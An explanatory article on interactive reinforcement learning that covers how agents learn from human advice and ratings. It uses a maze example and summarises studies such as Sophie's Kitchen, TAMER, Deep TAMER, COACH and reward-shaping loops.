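# Learning from Human Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning, and Choosing Between the Advice and the Learned Policy

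## How an agent learns from reward and advice together

In interactive reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act partly by trial and error and partly from a person who watches it. The person may rate the program's last action, suggest the next one, or take over the controls for a while. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found applications in robotics, video games and dialogue systems. They wrote that the main reason to involve a person is that basic reinforcement learning may need millions of samples of experience to find a good way of behaving, and a person can steer the program early towards situations that bring reward. They considered it still unclear how to design methods that carry over to new tasks and suit different kinds of user.

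The idea of giving a program advice is almost as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), which McCarthy first presented in November 1958 and later authors often date to 1959, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in formal languages. McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences, so that it could take in facts as well as orders. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), the first advice-taking system to be built dates from 1981 and used general rules for a card game. In 1992 Clouse and Utgoff gave a learning program instructions about its current situation, and in 1996 Maclin and Shavlik supplied if-then rules and hand-written programs.

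In interactive reinforcement learning, the task usually has its own reward, and people advise the agent on single actions while it is still working. When language models are trained on people's preferences, people instead compare finished outputs, and the reward comes from those comparisons. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) drew this contrast in *Explore, Exploit or Listen* between their own method and one that learns a reward from preferences between stretches of behaviour.

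### Reward and the value of an action

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward (a single number) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. This is hard because the action responsible for a reward may come long before it.

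A four-by-four maze illustrates this. The agent starts in the top left corner. The route to the exit runs down the left side, along the bottom row, up the right side and then one square left, to the third square of the top row. It takes ten moves. The only junction is at the second square of the bottom row, where a side passage leads up into the middle of the maze and reaches a dead end after five squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Reaching the exit earns 10 points and ends the attempt. Every other move earns nothing.

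Discounting makes the agent prefer shorter routes to the exit. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the final move into the exit is worth 10, the move before it is worth 9, and the first move is worth about 3.9.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of this quantity: the total future reward, discounted, that follows from taking a given action in a given state. An agent with correct Q-values needs no map, because it can simply take the action with the highest value on each square. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move. Najar and Chetouani give the correction in its standard form:

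Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate, based on the reward and the next state, and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the update moves the previous estimate toward the new one.

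Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent stands in the top right corner and moves left into the exit for the first time. The reward is 10 and nothing follows the exit, so the new Q-value is 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5. On the next attempt, the agent comes up the right side and moves into the corner from the square below. This move earns no reward, but the corner now has an action worth 5, so the new estimate for "up" is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. If the agent then exits again, the estimate for moving left rises from 5 to 7.5. In this way, value spreads slowly back from the exit towards the start. An agent that walked straight to the exit every time would need ten trips before any estimate for the starting square changed.

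An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to settle on the first route that works and may never find a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Why a hint helps

Until the agent first reaches the exit, all its Q-values are 0, so it has no reason to prefer one direction and moves at random. After each move that doesn't reach the exit, the updated Q-value is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. On average, a random walker in this maze needs 340 moves to reach an exit that is ten moves away, and only the last move changes a Q-value.

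If a person says "right" whenever the agent stands at the junction, and the agent obeys there but moves at random everywhere else, the average falls from 340 moves to 106. Advice about this one square helps so much because it keeps the agent out of the side passage and stops it from drifting back past the junction. With correct advice on every square, the agent gets out in ten moves. These figures cover only the first arrival at the exit, which starts the learning.

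The benefit of advice depends on how hard the reward is to find. Lin and colleagues tested an agent that learned to find an object in three-dimensional mazes modelled on the game Minecraft, with a program giving the advice instead of a human. Advice sped up learning on the hard map but did not help on the easy one, where the agent soon found the best route unaided.

### From a table to a network

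The small maze needs one table entry for each square and direction. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, and an agent would hardly ever see the same one twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates a Q-value for every action from the screen, so experience with one screen also changes the estimates for similar ones. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) took in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the same target as in the maze, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Of the seven Atari games tested, the method beat all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. By 2015 a DQN was playing 49 Atari games at about the level of a professional games tester.

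The network needed a second technique, experience replay. The agent stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in memory, and each update uses a random batch of stored steps, 32 in the 2013 work. Random draws break up runs of similar game frames, which would otherwise make training unstable. Replay also lets the agent use one experience many times. In the maze, reaching the exit once could then raise the estimates for several squares along the route.

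Replaying past experience makes advice more useful. A success that the agent reached only because of advice is rare in its memory, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists the repeated use of rare experience as one of the main benefits of replay. The paper's method, which replays more informative memories more often, did better than uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Those tests involved no advisor, so the benefit for advice is inferred from how replay works.

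Replay cannot help an agent that has never received a reward. Mnih and colleagues began with ε at 1, so that every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. This works in games where random play occasionally scores points, but it fails in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reports a substantial improvement over earlier learning methods on these two games. Hosu and Rebedea started the agent's attempts from positions sampled from recorded human play. The recordings put the agent in places it would seldom have reached by chance, though they were not advice in the ordinary sense. Action advice, which suggests what to do now, has a similar effect one step at a time.

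### Learning from an action that someone else chose

An agent that uses Q-learning can learn properly from actions its advisor chose, because Q-learning is an off-policy method. It learns the value of the policy that always takes the best action, even when a different policy chose the actions it learns from.

Q-learning can learn from an action whether it came from a random draw, the agent's own policy or a person. Its update needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. In the earlier example, the agent moves up into the corner from the square below, and the best action in the corner has a Q-value of 5. If the agent's next move is a random step back down, with a Q-value of 0, Q-learning still raises the estimate for "up" to 2.25, since the agent could have gone on to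 the exit. SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually selects, so it would leave the estimate at 0.

The result of the advised action changes the Q-value, but the person's opinion of the action does not. This gives some protection against bad advice. If the person says "up" at the junction, the agent loses time in the side passage but correctly records that the move earned nothing. The drawback is that useful information in good advice is also ignored. A person who says "right" knows something about the junction, but plain Q-learning doesn't reflect that knowledge in its Q-values until the agent has reached the exit and the value has propagated back to the junction.

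The proof that Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns the correct values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent that only followed advice would therefore never learn the value of the alternatives and could not tell when the advisor was wrong. The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a table. Mnih and colleagues cited earlier findings that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that the estimates keep growing instead of settling. They used experience replay to address this in practice, but did not guarantee that it would prevent divergence.

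### Three sources for the next action

An agent with an advisor can choose a random action to explore, follow its learned policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value, or follow the advice. Lin and colleagues used a separate component, the arbiter, to choose among these options. The agent should shift from the advice to its learned policy during training, because even mediocre advice beats an untrained policy, but a well-trained policy may be better than the person who helped train it.

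Most published tests replace the human advisor with a simulated one, a program often called an oracle. Lin and colleagues built theirs by labelling every position and facing direction in the maze with the best action. The experimenter then makes the oracle less reliable by setting its accuracy, the share of its advice that is right, and its frequency, the share of occasions on which it gives advice. These settings imitate human advisors, who misunderstand the task, tire, make slips and do not comment on every move.

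If an agent in the sixteen-square maze moves at random without advice, it takes an average of 340 moves to reach the exit for the first time. If it follows every hint it gets, and wrong hints are spread evenly over the three wrong directions, hints that are 80 per cent accurate reduce the average to 27 moves when given at half of all steps, and to 122 when given at one step in ten. Hints that are 25 per cent accurate don't help, because a random choice among four directions is right just as often. Lin and colleagues had their simulated advisor judge each possible action as good or bad, which raises the accuracy of chance to 50 per cent. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the advisor had to answer.

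Simulated advisors are inexpensive and repeatable, and they let an experimenter vary one setting while holding the other constant. However, their mistakes differ from human ones. Lin and colleagues noted that random errors can produce advice no sensible person would give, such as repeatedly telling the agent to walk into a wall. People are more likely to err consistently, such as by misreading the same junction every time, and a setting that only controls the rate of random errors does not reproduce that pattern. A good result with a simulated advisor shows that the method can use advice with those statistical properties, but only a test with people can show whether it can use human advice.

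The designer of such a system must decide what to ask the person for and, if the answer is ratings of past actions, how to use them to improve the policy. The arbiter needs a rule for choosing between the advice and the learned policy at each step, based on the policy's confidence and the advisor's reliability. Since people won't answer questions all day, the designer must also decide when a question is worth asking. Some tasks move too fast for suggestions, so the person has to take control and later give it back. A hint about a maze junction is worth storing because it will still be true on the next visit. An evaluation should count the person's time and attention, and it should cover several tasks because success in one maze doesn't show that a method works elsewhere.

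## Choosing what to ask the person for

A person watching the agent at the maze junction can help in several ways, which Najar and Chetouani sorted by when the information arrives and what it refers to. General advice comes before training and does not depend on the agent's location. Contextual advice comes during the task and takes part of its meaning from the agent's current state, so the person has to give it at the right moment. They call contextual advice guidance when it concerns what the agent should do next, and feedback when it concerns what the agent has just done. The person only communicates when giving any of this advice. Najar and Chetouani separately treat demonstrations, in which the person performs the task to show how it is done.

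### Five signals in the maze

A good general rule can tell the agent what to do in many states. A rule for the maze might be "if the way to the right is open, go right". It is correct at three squares of the bottom row, including the junction, but wrong at the first square of the side passage, where going right leads further towards the dead end. The person writing a rule has to foresee such exceptions and know what the agent can sense, but there is no hurry because the agent has not started yet. People usually give rules as text, either in a formal language or in ordinary sentences that a program translates into if-then rules.

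Guidance, in its narrow sense, limits the agent to some of its possible actions. At the junction, the person could say "stay on the bottom row", which leaves only left and right. The person needs only a rough idea of where to look, but has to give the guidance before the agent moves. A common way to give it is to point at an object or region on a screen.

Action advice is guidance that narrows the agent's options to one, such as "right". The person must know the best move and give it in time, by key, speech or gesture. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list studies in which people steered a simulated cleaning robot by voice. The person may also name a larger goal, such as "go to the bottom right corner", and leave the agent to work out the moves. Action advice is easy to phrase because the person doesn't have to say when it applies. The agent has to infer that, including whether "right" at a junction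 also applies at the next square.

The person gives evaluative feedback after the agent moves. For example, the agent turns up into the side passage and the person says "bad". The person has to recognise a mistake but doesn't have to know the right move, and two buttons are enough. Other systems have used a slider, tone of voice or brain signals. The person has to respond before the agent does something else.

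With corrective feedback, the person says "you should have gone right" after the agent has gone up. The person needs as much knowledge as for action advice, but only has to speak when something goes wrong. The program must attach the correction to the square the agent just left. The interface needs a signal for every action, so it takes more work to build than a pair of buttons.

The program has to assign a meaning to each key press, word or gesture. Designers usually fix the meanings in advance, which stops people from using their own words. Some systems learn the meanings instead. Najar and Chetouani describe a robot, built by Grizou and colleagues in 2013, that learned to interpret spoken instructions and ratings while it worked out which of a known set of tasks the speaker wanted it to do.

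### How much an answer is worth

Suppose exactly one of the four actions at the junction is right and the agent does not know which. Correct action advice identifies the right action, and so does a correction. Guidance that narrows the choice to two actions leaves the agent with an even chance of picking the right one. "Bad" rules out one action and leaves three. "Good" also identifies the right action, but an agent that picks at random receives it only one time in four.

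An agent that never repeats an action once the person has called it bad needs 2.25 ratings on average to find the right one among four. It needs one rating with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/2, because after three ratings it can always work out the answer. Over the ten squares of the route, ten hints therefore replace about 22 ratings. The agent also has to make a move to get each rating, and after a wrong turn it has to find its way back before it can try again. The gap widens with more actions. If one action in seven is right, the agent needs about 3.9 ratings on average, but one correct hint is still enough.

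Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. At the junction, correct action advice gives 2 bits, guidance that narrows the choice to two actions gives 1 bit, and a rating of "bad" gives about 0.4 bits. Rating a randomly chosen action gives 0.8 bits on average, including the cases where the answer is "good".

These figures assume that the person is always right, but some questions are harder than others. Someone who cannot say which way leads to the exit may still see that walking into a wall is a mistake. If wrong hints are spread evenly over the three wrong directions, a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time gives 0.96 bits, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gives 0.64. A perfectly reliable rating therefore gives more information than a hint that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time. The calculation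 also assumes that only one action is right. When several are, a hint identifies one and gives no information about the rest.

### How people used a rating bar

The arithmetic depends on people using a signal the way the designer intended. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested this with 18 people who taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each, and the robot learned by ordinary Q-learning.

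Participants dragged the mouse up or down to set a coloured bar between −1 and 1, which the program treated as reward. They could not give instructions. If they clicked on an object first, the message was about that object, but the learning program ignored which object they chose. The researchers recorded it only to see what people were trying to communicate. Participants trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary and earned between 5 and 10 dollars, depending on how much of the cake it could then bake alone. All but one taught it the task.

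On average, 69.8 per cent of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Several said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggested that, because a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a negative reward, people may have concluded that it was ignoring them.

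Generous praise makes "good" less informative. A person at the maze junction might approve every correct move and, to encourage the agent, three in five wrong moves. If the agent moves at random and one move in four is correct, 70 per cent of the ratings are positive, but only 36 per cent of the approved moves are correct. A "bad" from this person still rules out a move, because they approve every correct one.

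Participants also used the bar to steer what the robot did next. Eight of them gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object the robot had last used. In the clearest case, 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot stood in front of it, which only makes sense as a suggestion to pick it up. Q-learning credits such praise to the previous action, so if the robot had just put down the spoon, it learned that putting down the spoon was good.

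People adapted to the robot during training. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects after noticing, correctly, that it made no difference. Thomaz and colleagues had expected participants to tire and give fewer rewards, but the number rose over the first three quarters of training, and the average for the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action. Participants said they gave more once they saw that the robot was learning. This timing is a poor fit for Q-learning, which gains more from early rewards.

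### Giving guidance its own channel

Thomaz and Breazeal then added a second signal, guidance. People still gave feedback by dragging with the left mouse button, but they could now also right-click an object to limit the robot's next choice to actions involving that object. An expert trained 20 agents under a fixed protocol, some with guidance and some without. With guidance, the robot needed 39 per cent fewer actions to learn the task, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable Robots*. Among ordinary players, the reduction was 55 per cent. Guidance narrowed the robot's choices and also let people make suggestions they would otherwise have expressed through rewards. The comparison doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the reduction.

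The 2008 article covers three further changes to the game. In one, the robot looked at the objects it was considering before it acted, and for longer when it was unsure. People then gave more guidance when the robot was unsure and less when it was not. Another change let people reward the robot itself, separately from its actions, and positive and negative ratings became more balanced. This supports the idea that some of the surplus praise had been encouragement.

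The last change was to how Sophie responded to criticism. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) argued in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that a negative rating is also about what the person wants to happen next. They had Sophie undo the criticised action where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Nearly 100 people tried the game online, and with the undo response, the average number of failed attempts per session fell from 6.9 to 4.4. Sophie also finished its first cake in 21 per cent fewer actions.

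People also criticise actions before they are complete, as when a child reaches for something dangerous. TAMER trains an agent from a person's ratings (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*). *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (Knox, Breazeal and Stone, 2012) redesigned it to accept ratings of what a robot is about to do as well as what it has done. A robot could then learn to avoid an accident without having one. The person has to be able to see what the robot is about to do, so the robot needs some equivalent of Sophie's gaze.

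### Late answers

A rating meant for a past action can still be credited to the wrong one. Suppose the agent makes one move per second and the person takes slightly longer than that to react. The agent correctly steps from the bottom left corner to the junction, then wrongly turns up into the side passage. The "good" for the step to the junction arrives just after the turn, so a program that credits the latest move rewards the mistake. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that feedback may refer to one state or to a whole sequence, so the person might instead have been approving the entire trip down the left side.

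Late action advice causes a different error. If the person says "right" for the junction but the agent has already gone up, the agent receives the advice on the first square of the side passage, where moving right takes it deeper in.

One remedy is to spread each rating over the agent's recent actions. According to Najar and Chetouani, TAMER distributed a rating backwards over the actions within a fixed time window. If the window covers two moves and splits the rating equally, each "good" for reaching the junction gives half its credit to that step and half to whatever the agent did next. While the agent still chooses at random at the junction, the misplaced half is divided among four actions, so each gets an eighth of the credit on average, less than the correct step's half. Once the agent always turns up, which is the wrong turn, that action gets half the credit on every visit. Spreading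 therefore works best early, when the agent's behaviour still varies.

Making the agent wait is simpler. Sophie's Kitchen paused briefly after each action, but the robot then continued whether or not the person had responded. If two rewards arrived during one step, the program kept only the later one. People can also comment on a recording and attach each remark to the right moment, but then the agent gets no help while it is acting.

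### What silence means

People do not answer every time, so the program needs a way to handle their silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) studied this with 26 volunteers who rated recorded games of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and the volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They pressed neither key about 30 per cent of the time.

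Everyone first rated two videos without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups rated the same videos again, mirrored left to right so they looked new.

A Q-learning agent used the ratings as evidence about which action was right. Every agent eventually learned to play these boards well, so Cederborg and colleagues compared average scores over the first 1,000 games, which reflect how quickly each agent learned.

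| Source of the ratings | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence counts as good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence counts as bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their ratings less useful. The open instruction always came first, so practice or boredom may have contributed to its advantage over the other two instructions. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two groups of 13, because both went through the same sequence.

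The simulated advisor did worse than people under the open instruction because it evaluated moves against only one winning strategy. It marked any move outside that strategy as bad, even if the move also led to a win. The volunteers approved of several ways to win.

Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence while leaving the ratings unchanged. The agent learned faster when it counted unrated moves as good, even when the raters had been told that silence would count as bad. This is weaker evidence about what people mean by silence than it seems, because the researchers had played the recorded games themselves, much better than chance. An unrated move was therefore fairly likely to be good, whatever the volunteer meant by not rating it. The agent also did better with invented ratings that called every recorded move good than with ones that called every move bad.

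What a person's silence says about a move depends on the agent's skill as well as the person's habits. Suppose a person lets half of all correct moves pass without comment, but only one mistake in ten. If the agent is right half the time, five out of six unrated moves are correct. If it picks at random among four directions, only one of which is correct, the share falls to five out of eight. With a person who praises nine correct moves in ten and overlooks half the mistakes, only one unrated move in six is correct when the agent is right half the time. A fixed reading of silence can therefore become wrong as the agent improves, or when another person takes over. A third key for "no opinion" would remove some of the guesswork, but it would give the person one more key to press.

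### Matching the signal to the task

Which signal to ask for depends mainly on what the person knows and how much time the task allows. The last column lists symptoms a designer could look for in the training logs.

| Signal | Where it fits | How a poor choice shows in training |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | An expert knows the task beforehand and the same situation recurs in many states | The agent makes the same mistake in every state that the rule's author did not foresee |
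| Guidance to a few actions | The person knows roughly where to look, and the agent has many actions to choose from | Learning is no faster than without help, or it stalls because the right action lies outside the suggested set |
| Action advice | The person knows the best move and the agent can wait for it | Hints take effect one step late, or performance collapses when the person stops |
| Evaluative feedback | The person can recognise good play without being able to produce it, and mistakes are cheap | Most ratings are positive while the agent still fails, or people rate things the agent has not yet done |
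| Corrective feedback | The agent is mostly right and the person can name the better action | Corrections stay frequent, or expensive mistakes happen before anyone can correct them |

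## Turning ratings of past actions into a better policy

The agent moves up into the side passage and the person presses "bad". The program must then use that press to change the policy. It can subtract from the agent's reward, treat the press as a judgment of the agent's recent behavior, or count it as evidence that "up" is the wrong action on that square. The same presses can produce very different agents, depending on which interpretation the designer chooses.

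### Ratings as extra reward

The simplest method, called reward shaping, gives each rating a number, such as 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and adds it to the reward from the task. Najar and Chetouani write this as R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the task's reward and Rʰ is the number given to the person's rating. Q-learning then uses R′ in place of R.

The designer has to decide how many points a rating is worth, and a bad choice can stop the agent from finishing. Suppose a person praises every move along the route through the maze, including the move into the exit, and says nothing when the agent steps back. The agent stands in the top right corner, one move from the exit. If praise is worth 1 point, leaving earns 10 + 1 = 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeatedly stepping down and coming back up for praise is worth only about 4.7 in total. If praise is worth 3 points, leaving earns 13 but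 going back and forth is worth 14.2, so an agent that maximises its reward never leaves, even though every rating is correct.

The loop would disappear if the person criticised each backward step as strongly as they praised each forward one, because the total reward for every round trip would then be slightly negative. In general, extra reward is safe when it equals the change in some score assigned to each state, because an agent that retraces its steps then loses whatever it gained. People's ratings rarely balance this way. For example, about 70 per cent of the rewards that Sophie's trainers gave were positive.

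Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, ran into such loops with a simulated advisor in small versions of the arcade games Frogger and Pac-Man. Winning either game earned 500 points. In Frogger, where the player crosses a road between moving cars, they had to limit each rating to 1 point, because a larger value could trap the agent in an endless loop when ratings were rare or sometimes wrong. In Pac-Man, each rating was worth 100 points. The agent also stepped back and forth between neighbouring squares, but only until the ghost approached and forced it to move on.

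*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that reward shaping has worked in some applications, such as controlling a prosthetic arm and learning from users of an online chat room. It adds that the trainer must avoid giving ratings that the agent can exploit, which limits how the trainer can teach.

### Predicting the rating

TAMER avoids these loops because it never adds ratings up over time. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a person who rates a move has already considered where it leads. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task as states, actions and rewards.) The rating therefore already includes the long-term judgement that Q-learning would have to work out from delayed rewards.

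TAMER uses the ratings to train a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the person would rate action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In the corner of the maze, the model would predict 3 for moving into the exit and 0 for stepping down, so the agent would leave. It would do the same if praise were worth 1 point or 100, since only the order of the predictions matters. The model can predict ratings for similar situations the person has never rated, and the task doesn't need a reward of its own.

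With this approach, the agent can only be as good as the person's judgement. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris and had 19 people train agents on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The agents trained by people did much better early on, but many of the agents that learned from the task's reward later overtook them. Knox and Stone point out that people often have low standards.

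The original TAMER relied on simple models and on tasks that a few numbers could describe. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen. Nine people each played two games, practised giving ratings for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes.

Fifteen minutes of ratings is very little data for a network that takes images as input. Before anyone gave a rating, Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network to compress game screens from random play into 100 numbers from which the screens could be reconstructed. They then froze this part, so they only had to train two layers of 16 units each on the ratings. The program also stored every rating and made an extra update from the stored ratings every 10 time steps, while people gave a new rating about once every 25.

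For each update, the program compared the predicted rating of a past action with the rating h that the person gave:

error = w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w is the probability that the person's rating refers to a given action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a rating could refer to anything between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. At about 20 steps per second, each rating applied to about 76 steps. In a comparison with eight people, a narrower window that gave more weight to very recent actions produced worse results. Trainers tended to wait until the bowling pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were rating.

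On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. In a separate set of training sessions, the original TAMER with a linear model learned nothing useful from the same screens in the same time. Neither did two deep reinforcement learning methods of the period, which still did poorly on Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps. The result depends partly on the game. Bowling is easy to rate because a player makes only a few decisions per ball and sees within seconds how good they were. Warnell and colleagues did not test any other game.

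### Adding the task's reward back in

TAMER learns quickly from flawed ratings, while ordinary reinforcement learning is slow but follows the reward that defines the task. Knox and Stone wanted both benefits. In 2010 they tested eight ways of using finished rating models from two trainers to help a SARSA agent learn from the task's reward. Four were largely effective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone compared these four on Mountain Car and on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

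To count as a full success, an agent had to beat both SARSA alone and the rating model alone, in total reward over the whole run and in final performance. In the table, β sets the influence of the ratings. It shrank after every attempt, except in Q augmentation.

| Method | How it uses the predicted rating | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to the reward | Partial success | No significant effect |
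| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to the Q-value when choosing actions and when learning | Partial success | Full success, but a smaller gain than the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to the Q-value only when choosing actions | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest predicted rating with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose | Full success | Full success |

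Action biasing and control sharing also worked over a wider range of β, so a poor choice of β is less likely to make them fail. In both methods, the ratings influence which actions the agent tries, but the agent still learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. Reward shaping changes the reward itself and influences the agent's choices only indirectly. Knox and Stone concluded that ratings help more when they affect the choice of action than when they affect the Q-value updates.

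The evidence for this ranking comes from very few people. Each method ran at least 40 times on Mountain Car, but those runs reused the ratings of the same two trainers, and one of the authors trained the only model for the cart and pole. Repeating the runs averages out luck in the agent's learning, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change with a different trainer.

These agents also received all their ratings before they started learning from the task. Knox and Stone then adapted action biasing and control sharing so that a person could rate the agent's actions at any time. Their program raised the influence of the ratings in parts of the task where the person had recently given some, and slowly lowered it elsewhere.

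### Ratings as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER treats a person's ratings as if they depended only on the state and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

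The researchers told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them what that meant. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the first two walks, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step.

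People who had been watching a bad dog gave this step an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one. On average, people therefore praised the same step in the same place when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely in all three groups, with standard deviations above 20.

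MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such ratings resemble what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here the Q-value of action a is the return expected if the agent takes a and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions available in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 5 and 9. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one's advantage falls to about 5 − 9 = −4. The best action's advantage is then close to 0, so the person can stop praising it.

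The dog experiment shows that ratings depend on earlier behaviour, but not that they equal the advantage. A dog that takes the detour for the third time in a row is doing what it always does, so its step has an advantage of 0. Participants still gave the step a clearly negative rating, apparently to punish the dog for failing to improve.

The resulting algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether each result was better or worse than expected. COACH has no such critic and uses the person's ratings instead:

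θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ is the set of numbers that determine it. The rating is f, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) prevents common actions from gaining an advantage just because the person rates them more often.

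Suppose the agent at the maze junction picks each of the four directions with probability 0.25, and the policy stores a separate preference for each direction. With α set to 1, a single "good" worth 1 after a move to the right raises the probability of going right from 0.25 to 0.48, while a "bad" worth −1 would instead lower it to 0.11. If the person says nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

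To deal with late ratings, COACH credits each one to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones count for less, so a rating can strengthen a sequence of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of them trained it in five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each.

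The same trainer used TAMER, which learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues attributed part of the failure to how TAMER uses praise. They first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, which added up to a high predicted rating. Later they gave it one reward for staying still. This lowered TAMER's predicted rating for staying still, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely.

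MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH's update leads to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the ratings match the Q-value or the advantage under the current policy. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could settle on suboptimal behaviour whether the ratings reflected the right policy, the reward or the advantage. They proved that their variant, E-COACH, converges for each kind of rating.

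### COACH with a neural network

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to learn from images in Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, the resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, compresses the images with a network trained in advance and reuses stored ratings. It stores each rating with the short stretch of experience leading up to it, so that each reuse can credit the whole stretch.

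Deep COACH also keeps the policy's action probabilities close together, so a few ratings are enough to change which action the agent takes, and the trainer can see the effect. Arumugam and colleagues considered this important because people get frustrated and give up when an agent doesn't respond to them.

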